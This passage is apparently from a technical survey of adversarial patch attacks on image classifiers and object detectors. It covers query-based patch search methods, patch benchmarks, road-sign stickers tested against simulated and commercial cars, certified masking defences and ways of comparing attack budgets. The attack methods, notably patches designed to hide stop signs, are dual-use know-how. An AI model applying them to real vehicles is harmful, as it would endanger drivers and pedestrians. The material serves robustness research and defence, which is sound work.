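Keeping the changed pixels together helps an attacker who can only change the scene in front of the camera, but not one who can edit the image file. Each pixel of a photograph averages the light from a small area of the scene. If the camera moves back until everything looks half as wide, each new pixel covers the area of four old ones, so an isolated dot that filled one pixel now contributes only a quarter of the new pixel's colour. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels shrinks to 25 by 25 but keeps its coarse pattern, and the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT) to prepare it for the loss of detail.

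A sticker is a single object, so the attacker needs access to only one spot in the scene. Scattered dots or a faint change to every pixel would have to line up with exact pixels across the whole scene, including on objects the attacker can't reach.

### Patch attacks without gradients

An attacker without access to the target model can make a patch on a surrogate, but patches transfer poorly. When Croce and colleagues used PGD on a ResNet to make universal, targeted 50 by 50 patches, the patches succeeded only 3.3% of the time on VGG-16. Query attacks work better. The table gives untargeted ImageNet results for four of them, all against ordinary ResNets. DevoPatch comes from *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), and STROKE from the paper of the same name (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026).

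| Attack | Target returns | Changed region | Share of picture | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS (part of Sparse-RS) | Scores | One square | 0.8% | 2,808 | 79.5% |
| PatchAttack | Scores | Up to eight squares | 3.1% on average | 983 | 99.6% |
| DevoPatch | Label | One rectangle | 10.0% on average | 1,350 | 100% |
| STROKE | Scores | Many thin strokes | About 2% | 796 | 98.4% |

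The PatchAttack success rate is calculated from a drop in accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3%. DevoPatch was tested on a ResNet-152 and the others on a ResNet-50. Every attack with a higher success rate than Patch-RS also changed more of the image, so the table can't be used to rank the search methods.

#### Random search

Patch-RS adapts the idea behind Square Attack. It starts with a patch of randomly placed coloured squares at a random position. The attacker then uses each query to test one change, either a move of the whole patch or a new coloured square inside it, and keeps the change if the margin shrinks. The moves and squares get smaller as the search goes on, and in the last phase the attack adjusts one colour channel at a time.

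Targeted attacks are much harder. With a 40 by 40 pixel patch, which covers 3.2% of the picture, and up to 50,000 queries, Patch-RS succeeded on 72.7% of pictures against VGG-16 and 55.6% against the ResNet. It used an average of 22,912 and 30,290 queries respectively, counting failed attacks.

Random search can also make universal patches. Croce and colleagues measured each candidate's loss on 30 training pictures at random positions, and replaced the pictures and positions every 10,000 queries so that the patch wouldn't fit only those 30. After 100,000 queries, 50 by 50 pixel patches made VGG-16 predict the chosen class on 70.8% of new pictures. That is a lot of queries for one patch, but the attacker can then use it on any number of pictures without querying the target again.

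#### Reinforcement learning over textures

Earlier query attacks covered parts of the picture with plain rectangles. Yang and colleagues found that this works for untargeted attacks but rarely for targeted ones. With the best positions and colours their method found, plain rectangles covered 18.45% of the picture on average and produced the target class only 25.9% of the time on a ResNet-50. They argue this is because a plain rectangle removes information about the original object but adds none about the target.

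PatchAttack therefore pastes in textures. Before the attack, Yang and colleagues build a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They run training photographs through a VGG-19 network and record which of its internal features tend to occur together in the important parts of each picture. They then group the results into 30 clusters per class and generate one texture image from each cluster.

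The search then covers only five numbers per patch: two for its position in the picture, one for the texture, and two for where to cut it from the texture image. A small network, the agent, is trained by reinforcement learning to choose them. The agent picks values, the attacker sends the patched picture to the target, and the agent receives a reward that rises with the probability of the wanted class (or, in an untargeted attack, as the probability of the correct class falls). Training makes high-reward choices more likely. If one patch isn't enough, a new agent adds another.

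Larger patches save queries in targeted attacks. These are the results on the ResNet-50, with up to ten patches per picture:

| Size of each patch | Average share covered | Average queries | Target class reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.80% | 15,728 | 97.6% |
| 4% | 9.97% | 8,643 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 15.36% | 3,747 | 100% |

PatchAttack depends heavily on this freedom. When Croce and colleagues limited it to one patch, the untargeted attack succeeded on 49.0% of pictures with a 20 by 20 patch, and the targeted attack succeeded on only 6.0% with a 40 by 40 patch. The dictionary also requires a large collection of pictures from the target model's classes. Yang and colleagues built theirs from ImageNet's training set, but an attacker on a private system wouldn't have that system's training set.

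#### Evolution from labels alone

If the target returns only a label, most changes to a patch leave that label unchanged. Like HopSkipJump, DevoPatch gets around this by starting from an image the model already misclassifies. The attacker pastes a large rectangle from a photograph of another class over the same area of the original, then looks for the smallest rectangle that keeps the label wrong.

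Chen and colleagues don't optimise the content at all, so a candidate is just four whole numbers, the coordinates v of two opposite corners. The search keeps ten candidates and creates new ones by the rule

v_new = v_best + (v_a − v_b) + noise,

where v_best is the smallest successful rectangle so far, v_a and v_b are two others chosen at random, and the noise moves each coordinate by −1, 0 or 1. If the new rectangle still produces a wrong label and is smaller than the largest of the ten, it takes that one's place. As the ten candidates become more alike, v_a − v_b shrinks and the steps become finer.

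The attack begins with a success and only has to preserve it, so its 100% success rate matters less than the size of the final patch. In targeted attacks on the ResNet-152, the average patch covered 23.78% of the picture after 1,262 queries. A rectangle that size, cut from a photograph of the target class, may well show the target object. If it does, and hides much of the original, the model's new answer is hardly a mistake. In that comparison, Chen and colleagues did not test whether people would still give such pictures their original labels.

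Patch-RS is normally a score-based attack. When it received only the model's predicted label and used a patch almost the same size as DevoPatch's (10.05% of the picture), it succeeded on 55.4% of pictures with an average of 4,754 queries. DevoPatch's advantage comes largely from using content that the model already recognises as another class.

#### Thin strokes

STROKE draws thin coloured rectangles, typically 24 by 2 pixels, on the picture at any angle. It tries 25 random strokes, keeps the one that most reduces the score of the model's original label, and repeats. Once the strokes cover enough of the picture, it stops adding more and instead removes one at a time, trying 25 substitutes for each. About 21 strokes cover 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture if none overlap.

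STROKE falls between a single patch and a free choice of pixels. Its strokes don't have to touch, so it isn't a patch attack in the strict sense. Gupta and colleagues compared it with Patch-RS and with IMPACT, which uses several irregular patches. They ran all three on the same pictures and hardware, with a nominal limit of 2% and up to 10,000 queries.

| Attack on a ResNet-50 | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per picture |
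|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

The 2% limit is looser for STROKE because it applies to the average over the whole batch. Easy pictures need only a few strokes, which keeps the average low and lets difficult pictures receive more. If half the pictures stopped at 0.1%, the rest could reach 3.9% before the average hit the limit. This may explain some of STROKE's higher success rate, but it can't explain the hundredfold difference in running time between STROKE and IMPACT.

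STROKE did worse in targeted attacks, reaching the chosen class on 43.0% of pictures with the ResNet-50. Norm-bounded training offered no protection against the untargeted version. On a ResNet-50 with l-infinity training at 4/255, STROKE succeeded on every picture, using only 243 queries on average.

Gupta and colleagues also photographed attacked pictures with a phone, from 20 centimetres away and without tilt. STROKE's success rate fell from 99% on the digital images to 46% on the photographs, while IMPACT's fell from 85% to 52% under a similar procedure. STROKE's search doesn't randomly vary viewpoint or lighting, so it doesn't select strokes that still work after a camera has blurred them.

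## What have patch benchmarks found?

Making a new patch for every model takes a lot of computation, so the quickest patch benchmark, *ImageNet-Patch*, reuses ten universal patches. Each is 50 by 50 pixels and designed to make a network predict one particular class, such as "plate", "banana" or "electric guitar". The patches were each trained on three ordinary networks at once (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), then pasted at random angles and positions onto the 5,000 ImageNet photographs that RobustBench uses, which gives 50,000 test pictures. To test a new model, a developer only has to run it on those pictures.

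An attacker who made a patch for the model under test and chose where to put it would do more damage than the benchmark's patches, so accuracy on these pictures is a loose upper bound on accuracy under the worst patch. The patches' effect also depends heavily on which networks were used to make them. They reduce the accuracy of SqueezeNet, which was used, from 58.0% to 9.4%, but GoogLeNet, which was not, only drops from 69.7% to 46.9%.

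### How norm-trained networks rank

The benchmark's evaluation covers 127 models, with detailed results for 15. The table compares three ordinary networks with three ResNet-50s trained against l-infinity attacks. The fifth column shows accuracy with a patch divided by accuracy without one.

| Network | Training | No patch | With patch | Accuracy kept | Patch's target class predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
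| GoogLeNet | Ordinary | 69.7% | 46.9% | 67% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | Ordinary | 73.7% | 54.1% | 73% | 1.7% |
| Inception-v3 | Ordinary | 69.6% | 41.2% | 59% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | l-infinity | 62.5% | 49.5% | 79% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | l-infinity | 64.1% | 48.6% | 76% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 (Wong) | l-infinity | 53.5% | 38.5% | 72% | 0.3% |

In *ImageNet-Patch*, patches lower the accuracy of norm-trained networks by 13 to 16 percentage points and that of ordinary networks by 20 to 28, although the paper describes the drops as similar. The norm-trained networks also almost never predict the class the patch was made for. MobileNet, an ordinary network, is still the most accurate in the table on patched pictures because it started from a higher accuracy.

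The test probably overstates how well the norm-trained networks resist patches. All the patches were made on ordinary networks, and Djilani and colleagues found that attacks made on ordinary surrogates transfer badly to robust targets. A patch made on a robust network might work much better against these three ResNet-50s.

Training on more data can help more than norm-bounded training does. One network trained on a far larger collection of images falls only from 83.8% to 77.4% accuracy when patches are added. But another large-data network falls from 73.5% to 50.7%, so more data does not guarantee robustness either. Across all 127 models, accuracy without a patch predicts accuracy with one fairly well (correlation 0.85). With randomly generated patches the correlation is 0.99, which suggests that the optimised patterns exploit differences between models that plain occlusion does not.

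### How much position and size matter

*ImageNet-Patch* places its patches at random. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) introduced PatchMap, a dataset that records an ordinary ResNet-50's predictions with the same patches placed at every position on a 112 by 112 grid, two pixels apart. It covers the patches at their original size and shrunk to 25 by 25 and 10 by 10 pixels.

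An attack succeeds here if it changes the label of a picture that the network had classified correctly. The table gives success rates for two of the patches. "Guided" placement uses a separate segmentation network to mark the pixels that belong to an object, then puts the patch where it covers the most confidently marked pixels. Guided placement needs no access to the target network.

| Patch | Size in pixels | Share of picture | Random position | Guided position | Best position for each picture |
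|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 by 50 | 5.0% | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| Plate | 25 by 25 | 1.2% | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| Electric guitar | 50 by 50 | 5.0% | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| Electric guitar | 25 by 25 | 1.2% | 19% | 22% | 82% |

Cutting the plate patch to a quarter of its area halves its success rate at a random position but lowers it by only five percentage points at the best position. An attacker who can choose the position therefore needs a much smaller patch. Even the 10 by 10 versions, which cover 0.2% of the picture, succeed on 69% and 71% of pictures at their best positions. At the position that is worst for the network, the full-size guitar patch lowers confidence in the correct class by 71 percentage points on average, and the smallest version lowers it by 48.

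Covering the object explains only part of this. For the full-size patches, guided placement gains four to seven points over random placement, while the best position gains 45 points or more. The last column also takes the worst result from thousands of tries, so it includes pictures where almost any small change would change the predicted class. A plain grey square moved over the same grid would make the network misclassify some of them.

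The figures for PatchMap's smallest patch need confirmation. Patch-RS designs a 20 by 20 patch for each picture, which has four times as many pixels as that patch, and it succeeded on 79.5% of pictures against a ResNet-50. It would be surprising if a shrunken ready-made pattern came so close to that rate through position alone. PatchMap's first release also holds only about 100 million predictions. Covering every combination of picture, patch, size and position would take almost 19 billion, so the release can't contain a complete map for every picture.

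### Does l-infinity training help against patches?

It usually helps a little against ready-made patches. The results are mixed against patches made for the network itself, and even in the better results the network is still easy to fool.

In the newest of the ready-made tests, Kimhi and colleagues tried three of the patches on a ResNet-50 with fast l-infinity training. At random positions, the full-size plate patch succeeded on 36% of the pictures the network had classified correctly, compared with 39% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The training made more difference against a "typewriter keyboard" patch, cutting its success rate from 33% to 21%. At 25 by 25 pixels, the training reduced the success rates of all three patches from 18% or 19% to between 9% and 11%. These results have the same weakness as the *ImageNet-Patch* ones, because the patches come from ordinary networks. They also count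 only pictures that each network first classified correctly, which probably favours the norm-trained one, as in the semantic tests.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, used gradients to optimise attacks on two kinds of network. One recognises the faces of ten people in 224-by-224-pixel images, and the other recognises 16 kinds of traffic sign in 32-by-32-pixel images. All the attacks were digital. One filled a fixed set of small rectangles on a stop sign to imitate stickers, and the others placed a universal patch at random positions.

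The l-infinity networks below were trained with budgets of up to 16/255. The last column shows a defence by Wu and colleagues that trains on rectangles instead of faint noise. All figures are accuracy under attack.

| Attack | Ordinary | l-infinity training | Rectangle training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on stop signs | 25.0% | 42.5% | 90.5% |
| Traffic signs, patch over 5% of picture | 75.9% | 86.9% | 90.7% |
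| Traffic signs, 10% | 58.6% | 70.2% | 88.4% |
| Traffic signs, 25% | 22.5% | 40.8% | 58.7% |
| Faces, 5% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 98.7% |
| Faces, 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 97.8% |
| Faces, 15% | 19.4% | 28.9% | 97.2% |
| Faces, 25% | 5.8% | 19.0% | 24.2% |

On traffic signs, l-infinity adversarial training helped at every patch size. On faces, it made the network much worse against the smallest patch, which covered 5% of the image, and helped only when the patch was so large that the ordinary network almost completely failed. All eight l-infinity-trained face networks did worse than the ordinary one at 5%, so a single bad training setting doesn't explain the result. Against adversarial eyeglass frames, which covered 6.5% of the image, the best l-infinity-trained networks fell from under 70% accuracy to below 40% under strong attacks.

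Norm-bounded training also failed to stop STROKE, whose thin strokes fooled an l-infinity-trained ResNet-50 on every picture.

#### The size and concentration of the change

The training did work against the attacks it was meant for. Under an l-infinity attack at 4/255, the norm-trained face network in the table kept 83.8% accuracy, while the ordinary one kept 1.7%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the problem is the mismatch between the training attack and the patch.

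Patch attacks differ from norm-bounded attacks more in how far they can change each value than in the total change they allow. If full brightness counts as 1, a limit of 4/255 per value lets an attacker change the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet picture by about 2,360 in total. A 50 by 50 patch on a mid-grey background can change 7,500 values by up to 0.5 each, or 3,750 in total. The patch's total is about 1.6 times as large, but it can change each value it covers by 32 times as much.

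Training on norm-bounded attacks makes a network less sensitive to faint patterns spread over the image. This can weaken a patch somewhat, particularly one that relies on the same fragile features. But the network still needs strong edges and textures to recognize real objects, and a patch can display these at full contrast. A patch also hides whatever is behind it, such as part of a face, and training on faint patterns does not prepare a network for that missing information.

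Image size may explain why the training helped more on traffic signs. A patch covering 5% of a 32 by 32 traffic sign image has about 50 pixels, too few for much detail, while a patch covering 5% of a face image has about 2,500.

#### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues' own defence changes the allowed set of perturbations to match the attack. For each training image, it slides a grey rectangle across the image to find the position that raises the network's loss most, runs PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle, and trains the network on the result. A faster version uses the gradient to pick a few promising positions instead of trying them all.

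For the faces, the training rectangles covered about 10% of the picture. Accuracy was still 97.2% against patches covering 15%, but fell to 24.2% at 25%. Training with squares of about the same area kept accuracy at 44.1% against the 25% patches. The rectangle-trained networks also resisted attacks of other shapes, such as eyeglass frames and scattered stickers, much better than the norm-trained ones did. On traffic signs, the defence lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by a few points.

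### Patches on photographs of real road signs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark of 14,651 road signs in street photographs from around the world. Digital patches usually sit flat on the picture at full brightness, but the benchmark tilts each patch with its sign and matches the sign's lighting, so that it looks more like a real sticker.

Hingun and colleagues located reference points on each sign's outline and used them to work out how the sign tilts away from the camera. They also compared the sign's colours with those of a standard image of it, which gives a contrast factor α and a brightness shift β. The software then warps a patch P to fit the sign and replaces its colours with αP + β. Both steps have gradients, so an attacker can optimise a patch through them. To check realism, they photographed 11 real signs with and without a printed patch, in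 four scenes each, and chose the methods that best reproduced the photographs.

The targets are object detectors, which must both locate and classify each sign in the street scene. The attacker has full access to the detector but makes only one patch for each kind of sign, as someone printing stickers in bulk would. The attack succeeds if the detector misses or mislabels a sign that it detected correctly without the patch.

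The table shows results for a simpler version of the benchmark, which sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size. The small patch measures 10 by 10 inches, about 9% of the area of a 36-inch stop sign. The large attack uses two 10 by 20 inch patches, which together would cover 37% of the same sign. In the simple simulation, a standard drawing of a sign appears at a random place on a background photograph.

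| Detector | Patch | Simple simulation | Realistic rendering | Realistic, after training on patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Small | 73.1% | 39.2% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF | Small | 88.6% | 38.9% | 12.7% |
| DINO | Small | 56.9% | 28.0% | 0.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | Large | 99.6% | 82.0% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF | Large | 100% | 86.1% | 64.3% |
| DINO | Large | 96.4% | 83.5% | 4.3% |

The simple simulation overstates the small patch's success by 29 to 50 points. It also ranks the kinds of sign differently, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the error. Lighting accounts for much of the gap. Removing the lighting step raises success by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, because an unadjusted patch can be brighter and have more contrast than any printed patch could in that scene.

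Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat than earlier work suggested. They report that a clearly visible patch fools an undefended model on less than 28% of signs, but this figure fits only DINO. The small patch fools the other two detectors on about 39% of signs, and the large patch fools all three on more than 80%. Earlier demonstrations on real stop signs used patches of roughly the large size, which helps explain their high success rates.

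The last column comes from adversarial training on patches at random positions, so it doesn't measure the effect of l-infinity training. Oddly, on the version with 100 kinds of sign, the trained DINO detector misses 9.4% of signs with no patch but only 1.8% with a small one. Hingun and colleagues suspect it overfitted to the patches. They also tried a stronger attack that makes a separate patch for every sign. It succeeded 2.7% of the time against this detector, compared with 16.0% and 28.2% against the other two. They call for more research before anyone fully trusts these results.

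### Changing the viewpoint and distance

REAP tests each sign only from the angle at which it was photographed, whereas a sticker on a real sign stays the same while the camera moves. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from many photographs, so the evaluator can render it from any position. The reconstruction uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft, coloured blobs. The attacker designs the patch from a single "anchor view", and the software adds blobs to the object's surface until the patch looks right from that view. The patch then stays fixed as the viewpoint changes.

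To check the method, Yuan and Zhang printed the patches, attached them to seven real objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each object about 300 times. They then rendered each reconstruction from the same camera positions. The next table gives the share of views in which a vision transformer predicted the attacker's chosen class. The "flat overlay" warps the patch to match the viewpoint and pastes it onto the rendered picture, as ordinary digital tests do.

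| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
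| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |

At close range, the real patch stops working as the camera moves to the side, but the flat overlay suggests it still works 60% of the time. Beyond three metres, success drops to a quarter or less. The 66.9% success rate at one to three metres and a steep angle doesn't fit this pattern, possibly because the rows contain different mixes of objects and camera positions.

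Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement between their renderings and the photographs. That figure comes from comparing only the overall averages, 46.0% and 45.3%, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond three metres, AdvScene overstates success by about 15 to 17 percentage points, so they concentrate on near and middle distances in their larger tests.

Those tests cover 59 scenes centred on a single object and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, using 2,457 camera settings for each scene. Attacks succeed most often near the anchor view and less often as the camera turns, moves around the object or backs away. Rolling the camera has less effect because the patch keeps its size and shape in the picture. In the driving scenes, the drop in success depends on the direction of the camera shift. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so a shift in one direction may give a better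 view of the patch, while an equal shift the other way makes it look narrower.

Larger patches are more effective but still fail at difficult distances and angles. Expectation over transformation widens the range of views in which a patch works. Patches made without it had almost no success away from the anchor view. Most of the benefit came from random geometric changes, such as rotation, scale and perspective, while random blur and camera noise alone achieved very little.

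### From a missed sign to a car that doesn't stop

A driver-assistance system sees a sign in many frames as the car approaches, so fooling its detector in most of them may not be enough. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested five published combinations of attack and detector, all meant to hide stop signs, in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They printed the attacked signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them along the car's direction of travel, from 45 metres away down to 4. Averaged over all distances, the attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames.

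They then fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator. The simulated car had a tracker that links detections across frames, a route planner and a controller for its brakes and steering. It approached each sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, ten times at each speed, and never ran the stop line.

The attacks worked mainly at distances where missing the sign mattered little. One of them reduced a detector's success rate at 20 to 25 metres from 80.1% to 38.2%. But the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 miles per hour has to brake, so the tracker had registered the sign in time. However, the simulator may understate the danger because it drops each detection independently at random. In reality, the same patch seen from nearly the same distance is likely to cause several misses in a row.

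Attacks designed for the whole system can do much better. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks for the sizes at which a sign appears when the car must decide whether to brake. They report that this raised the rate of stop-line violations by around 70%, presumably in percentage points, since the earlier rate was zero.

#### Commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four unnamed car models from leading brands. The attacks used stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour speed-limit signs. These were transfer attacks, because the attacker had no access to the cars' software and designed the stickers using public machine-learning models. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United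 States in 2023.

Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. However, some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, so a low average does not mean that every model is safe. In one such case, the original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%.

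Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is what they call spatial memorisation. Once one of these systems detects a sign, it keeps the sign and its location in memory until the car has passed. Ordinary object tracking typically discards an object within about three seconds of last detecting it.

This makes hiding a sign much harder than faking one. Suppose an attack has an independent chance p of working each of the n times the system could detect the sign. Hiding a real sign requires the attack to work every time, which has probability pⁿ, while faking a sign requires it to work only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the chance of hiding the sign is 12%, while a fake sign is almost certain to register. When Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most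 6.6% of the time, even with full access to the detector.

### Defences that cover every position

All the accuracy figures above depend on which attacks were tried. For patches, a defender can sometimes prove that no attack of a given size would succeed, because a patch leaves most of the image untouched, and if the defender covers it, the pixels still visible are all original. Covering a region can't remove an l-infinity perturbation, which may alter every pixel.

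The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but can try enough masks to cover every possible position. A square patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 picture and has 193 possible positions in each direction, or 37,249 in all. A mask of 64 by 64 pixels hides every such patch that starts within a range of 33 positions in each direction, so six mask positions along each side, or 36 masks in all, are enough.

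Merely trying the masks doesn't reveal which one has hidden the patch. The 2021 defence *PatchCleanser* solves this by masking twice:

1. Put each of the 36 masks on the picture in turn and classify the results.
2. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
3. If not, note the majority label and take each masked picture that received a different one. Add every mask to it in turn as a second mask, and classify again.
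4. If all the second-round labels for one of these pictures match its first-round label, return that label.
5. If none of them passes this test, return the majority label.

To certify a picture, the defender checks that the network labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, that takes 666 predictions. If they are all correct, no patch of the stated size can change the final answer, whatever the patch looks like.

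At least one first-round mask hides the patch completely, and the network labels that masked picture correctly, so if all the first-round labels agree, they must be correct. If they disagree, a picture with a wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the picture whose first mask hid the patch will pass. If the correct label is in the majority, every picture with a minority label fails, so the defence returns the majority label.

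On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* reports 83.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 62.1% certified accuracy against a single square patch that covers 2% of the picture and can be placed anywhere. The certified accuracy is a lower bound that holds even if the attacker knows the network and the defence. For another 21.8% of pictures, the network is right without a patch but wrong under at least one pair of the defence's masks, so a successful attack is neither proved possible nor ruled out.

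The protection depends on setting a maximum patch size in advance. Larger masks cover larger patches but hide more of the object, which makes mistakes under two masks more likely. The masks in the example wouldn't cover the 50 by 50 patches of *ImageNet-Patch*, or STROKE's separate strokes scattered across the picture. Each classification also takes at least 36 runs of the network instead of one. In a physical scene, a sticker that covers 2% of the picture from ten metres away covers about 8% from five, so a car driving towards it would soon be too close for the proof to apply.

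## How can attacks under different constraints be compared?

Suppose a model keeps 40% accuracy under a patch attack and 40% under AutoAttack. The patch attack can completely repaint one small square, while AutoAttack can slightly change every pixel, so the two figures measure accuracy on different sets of images. One attack may also have searched its set much more thoroughly than the other. AutoAttack usually gets close to the worst case on a model with useful gradients, but the PatchMap results showed that pasting a patch at random positions does not.

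Two attacks with the same allowed set can still get very different results because they search it differently. Dong and colleagues attacked random self-ensemble, a CIFAR-10 defence that adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. Every attack below had an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Access | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 79.7% |
| SPSA, another gradient estimator | Scores | 78.7% |
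| NATTACK, which learns a distribution of perturbations | Scores | 48.6% |
| Basic iterative method, similar to PGD | Full | 23.5% |

An evaluator who ran only NES would rate this defence above nearly every defence on RobustBench. Even the lowest figure may be too high. Croce and colleagues note that robustness measured on this benchmark is sometimes higher than the defences' own papers reported.

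A stronger search can fix the second problem, but to fix the first, an evaluator needs a common scale for deciding when two budgets are equal.

### Scales that measure the picture

Matching attacks by pixel norm gives odd results. Noise of 4/255 on every value of a standard ImageNet picture has an l-2 length of 6.1. A patch that turns black pixels white reaches the same length at about 12 pixels, so matching by l-2 length compares noise over the whole picture with a patch less than four pixels wide. Matching by l-infinity size is worse, because almost any useful patch has the maximum size.

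Perceptual distances such as LPIPS handle warping and recolouring better than Lp norms do. But LPIPS underrates a small, glaring patch because it averages over positions. It also relies on a neural network, so an attacker constrained by LPIPS can look for changes that the network underrates.

Human ratings avoid that weakness, but they can't rank changes that are all invisible or all obvious. If nobody notices noise of 1/255 or 2/255, the two budgets get the same rating, although one may do far more damage. A printed patch would be rated as edited at almost any size on a scale like SCOOTER's.

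The fraction of pixels changed is a sensible way to compare patches with each other. It does not work across attack types, because faint noise and a large hue shift both change 100% of the pixels. It also ignores how the changed pixels are arranged, even though scattered pixels can do more damage than a larger solid patch.

### The attacker's cost

Attacks that have nothing visual in common can be compared by the effort they take. Suya and colleagues cite an analysis of real attacks on machine-learning systems, which found that attackers prefer low-effort methods that are easy to automate, and that the relevant measure is the total effort of completing an attack. Because total effort is hard to measure, they use running time and the number of queries instead.

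Success rates alone do not show such differences when the task is easy. Almost every transfer attack fools an ordinary model nearly 100% of the time if the perturbation budget is large enough. Halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 can push success below 60%. The attacks' success rates then differ more, and their ranking may change.

Comparing attacks by the resources they require has two drawbacks. First, these resources have no common unit. Making 1,000 queries may be free for one attacker and get another's account blocked, and neither can be converted into the effort of climbing a pole to put a sticker on a sign. Second, the resources required depend as much on the state of the art in attacks as on the model. A better algorithm can greatly reduce the resources needed to attack a model that hasn't changed.

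### Damage to a model trained against the attack

Kang and colleagues set attack budgets by their effect on a reference model. They take an attack A at strength ε, adversarially train networks against A, and record the best accuracy any of them reaches under that attack. They call this the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε). They treat two attacks as equally strong if defences trained specifically against each do equally well.

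Each ImageNet-UA score for a single attack is an Unforeseen Attack Robustness score (UAR), which compares a model M with these specialists:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)].

Here Acc is M's accuracy under the attack. These are the reference accuracies, in per cent, for four of the attacks on the 100-class ImageNet subset:

| Attack | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ | Total |
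|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 | 362.8 |
| JPEG | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 356.2 |
| Elastic | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 449.6 |

A model that averages 40% accuracy over the six strengths, for a total of 240, scores 67 against JPEG and 53 against Fog, because the Fog specialist is more accurate than the JPEG specialist. Kang and colleagues add up the accuracies before dividing the model's total by the specialist's, which keeps the score stable. At the highest JPEG strength, the specialist is only 1.1% accurate, so a model with 2.2% accuracy would score 200 if that strength were scored alone.

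They choose the six strengths by trying a range that doubles at each step and picking the six whose reference accuracies are closest to those for l-infinity. This works only partly for Fog, since even the strongest setting leaves the specialist at 64.7% accuracy.

UAR measures a model's accuracy relative to a specialist's, so a model can score well and still be easy to attack. If a specialist keeps 10% accuracy and another model keeps 8%, the second model scores 80 while failing on 92% of the pictures. Poor adversarial training of the specialist also raises every other model's score, because the specialist's accuracy is in the denominator. Kang and colleagues had reason to worry about this with elastic attacks, because they weren't confident that their optimiser had fully solved the problem even with three times the usual number of steps. Using UAR for a patch or a chain of colour changes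 also requires training the specialists first, which can take more computation than the rest of the benchmark.

None of these scales is likely to suit every purpose, so the choice has to depend on the comparison being made.

### Why curves tell more than single points

Comparing defenses at a single perturbation budget can miss a change in their ranking. Dong and colleagues compared ordinary PGD adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on unaltered images against the stability of the predictions. On CIFAR-10, under the basic iterative method at a budget of 8/255, TRADES kept 56.8% accuracy and PGD training kept 48.3%. Under white-box attacks, TRADES was still ahead at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but behind at 0.15 (about 38/255).

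Some of the labels behind that reversal may no longer be right at 0.15, because people in the study by Sharif and colleagues already made more mistakes at 0.1. A curve should mark the largest budget at which people have checked the labels.

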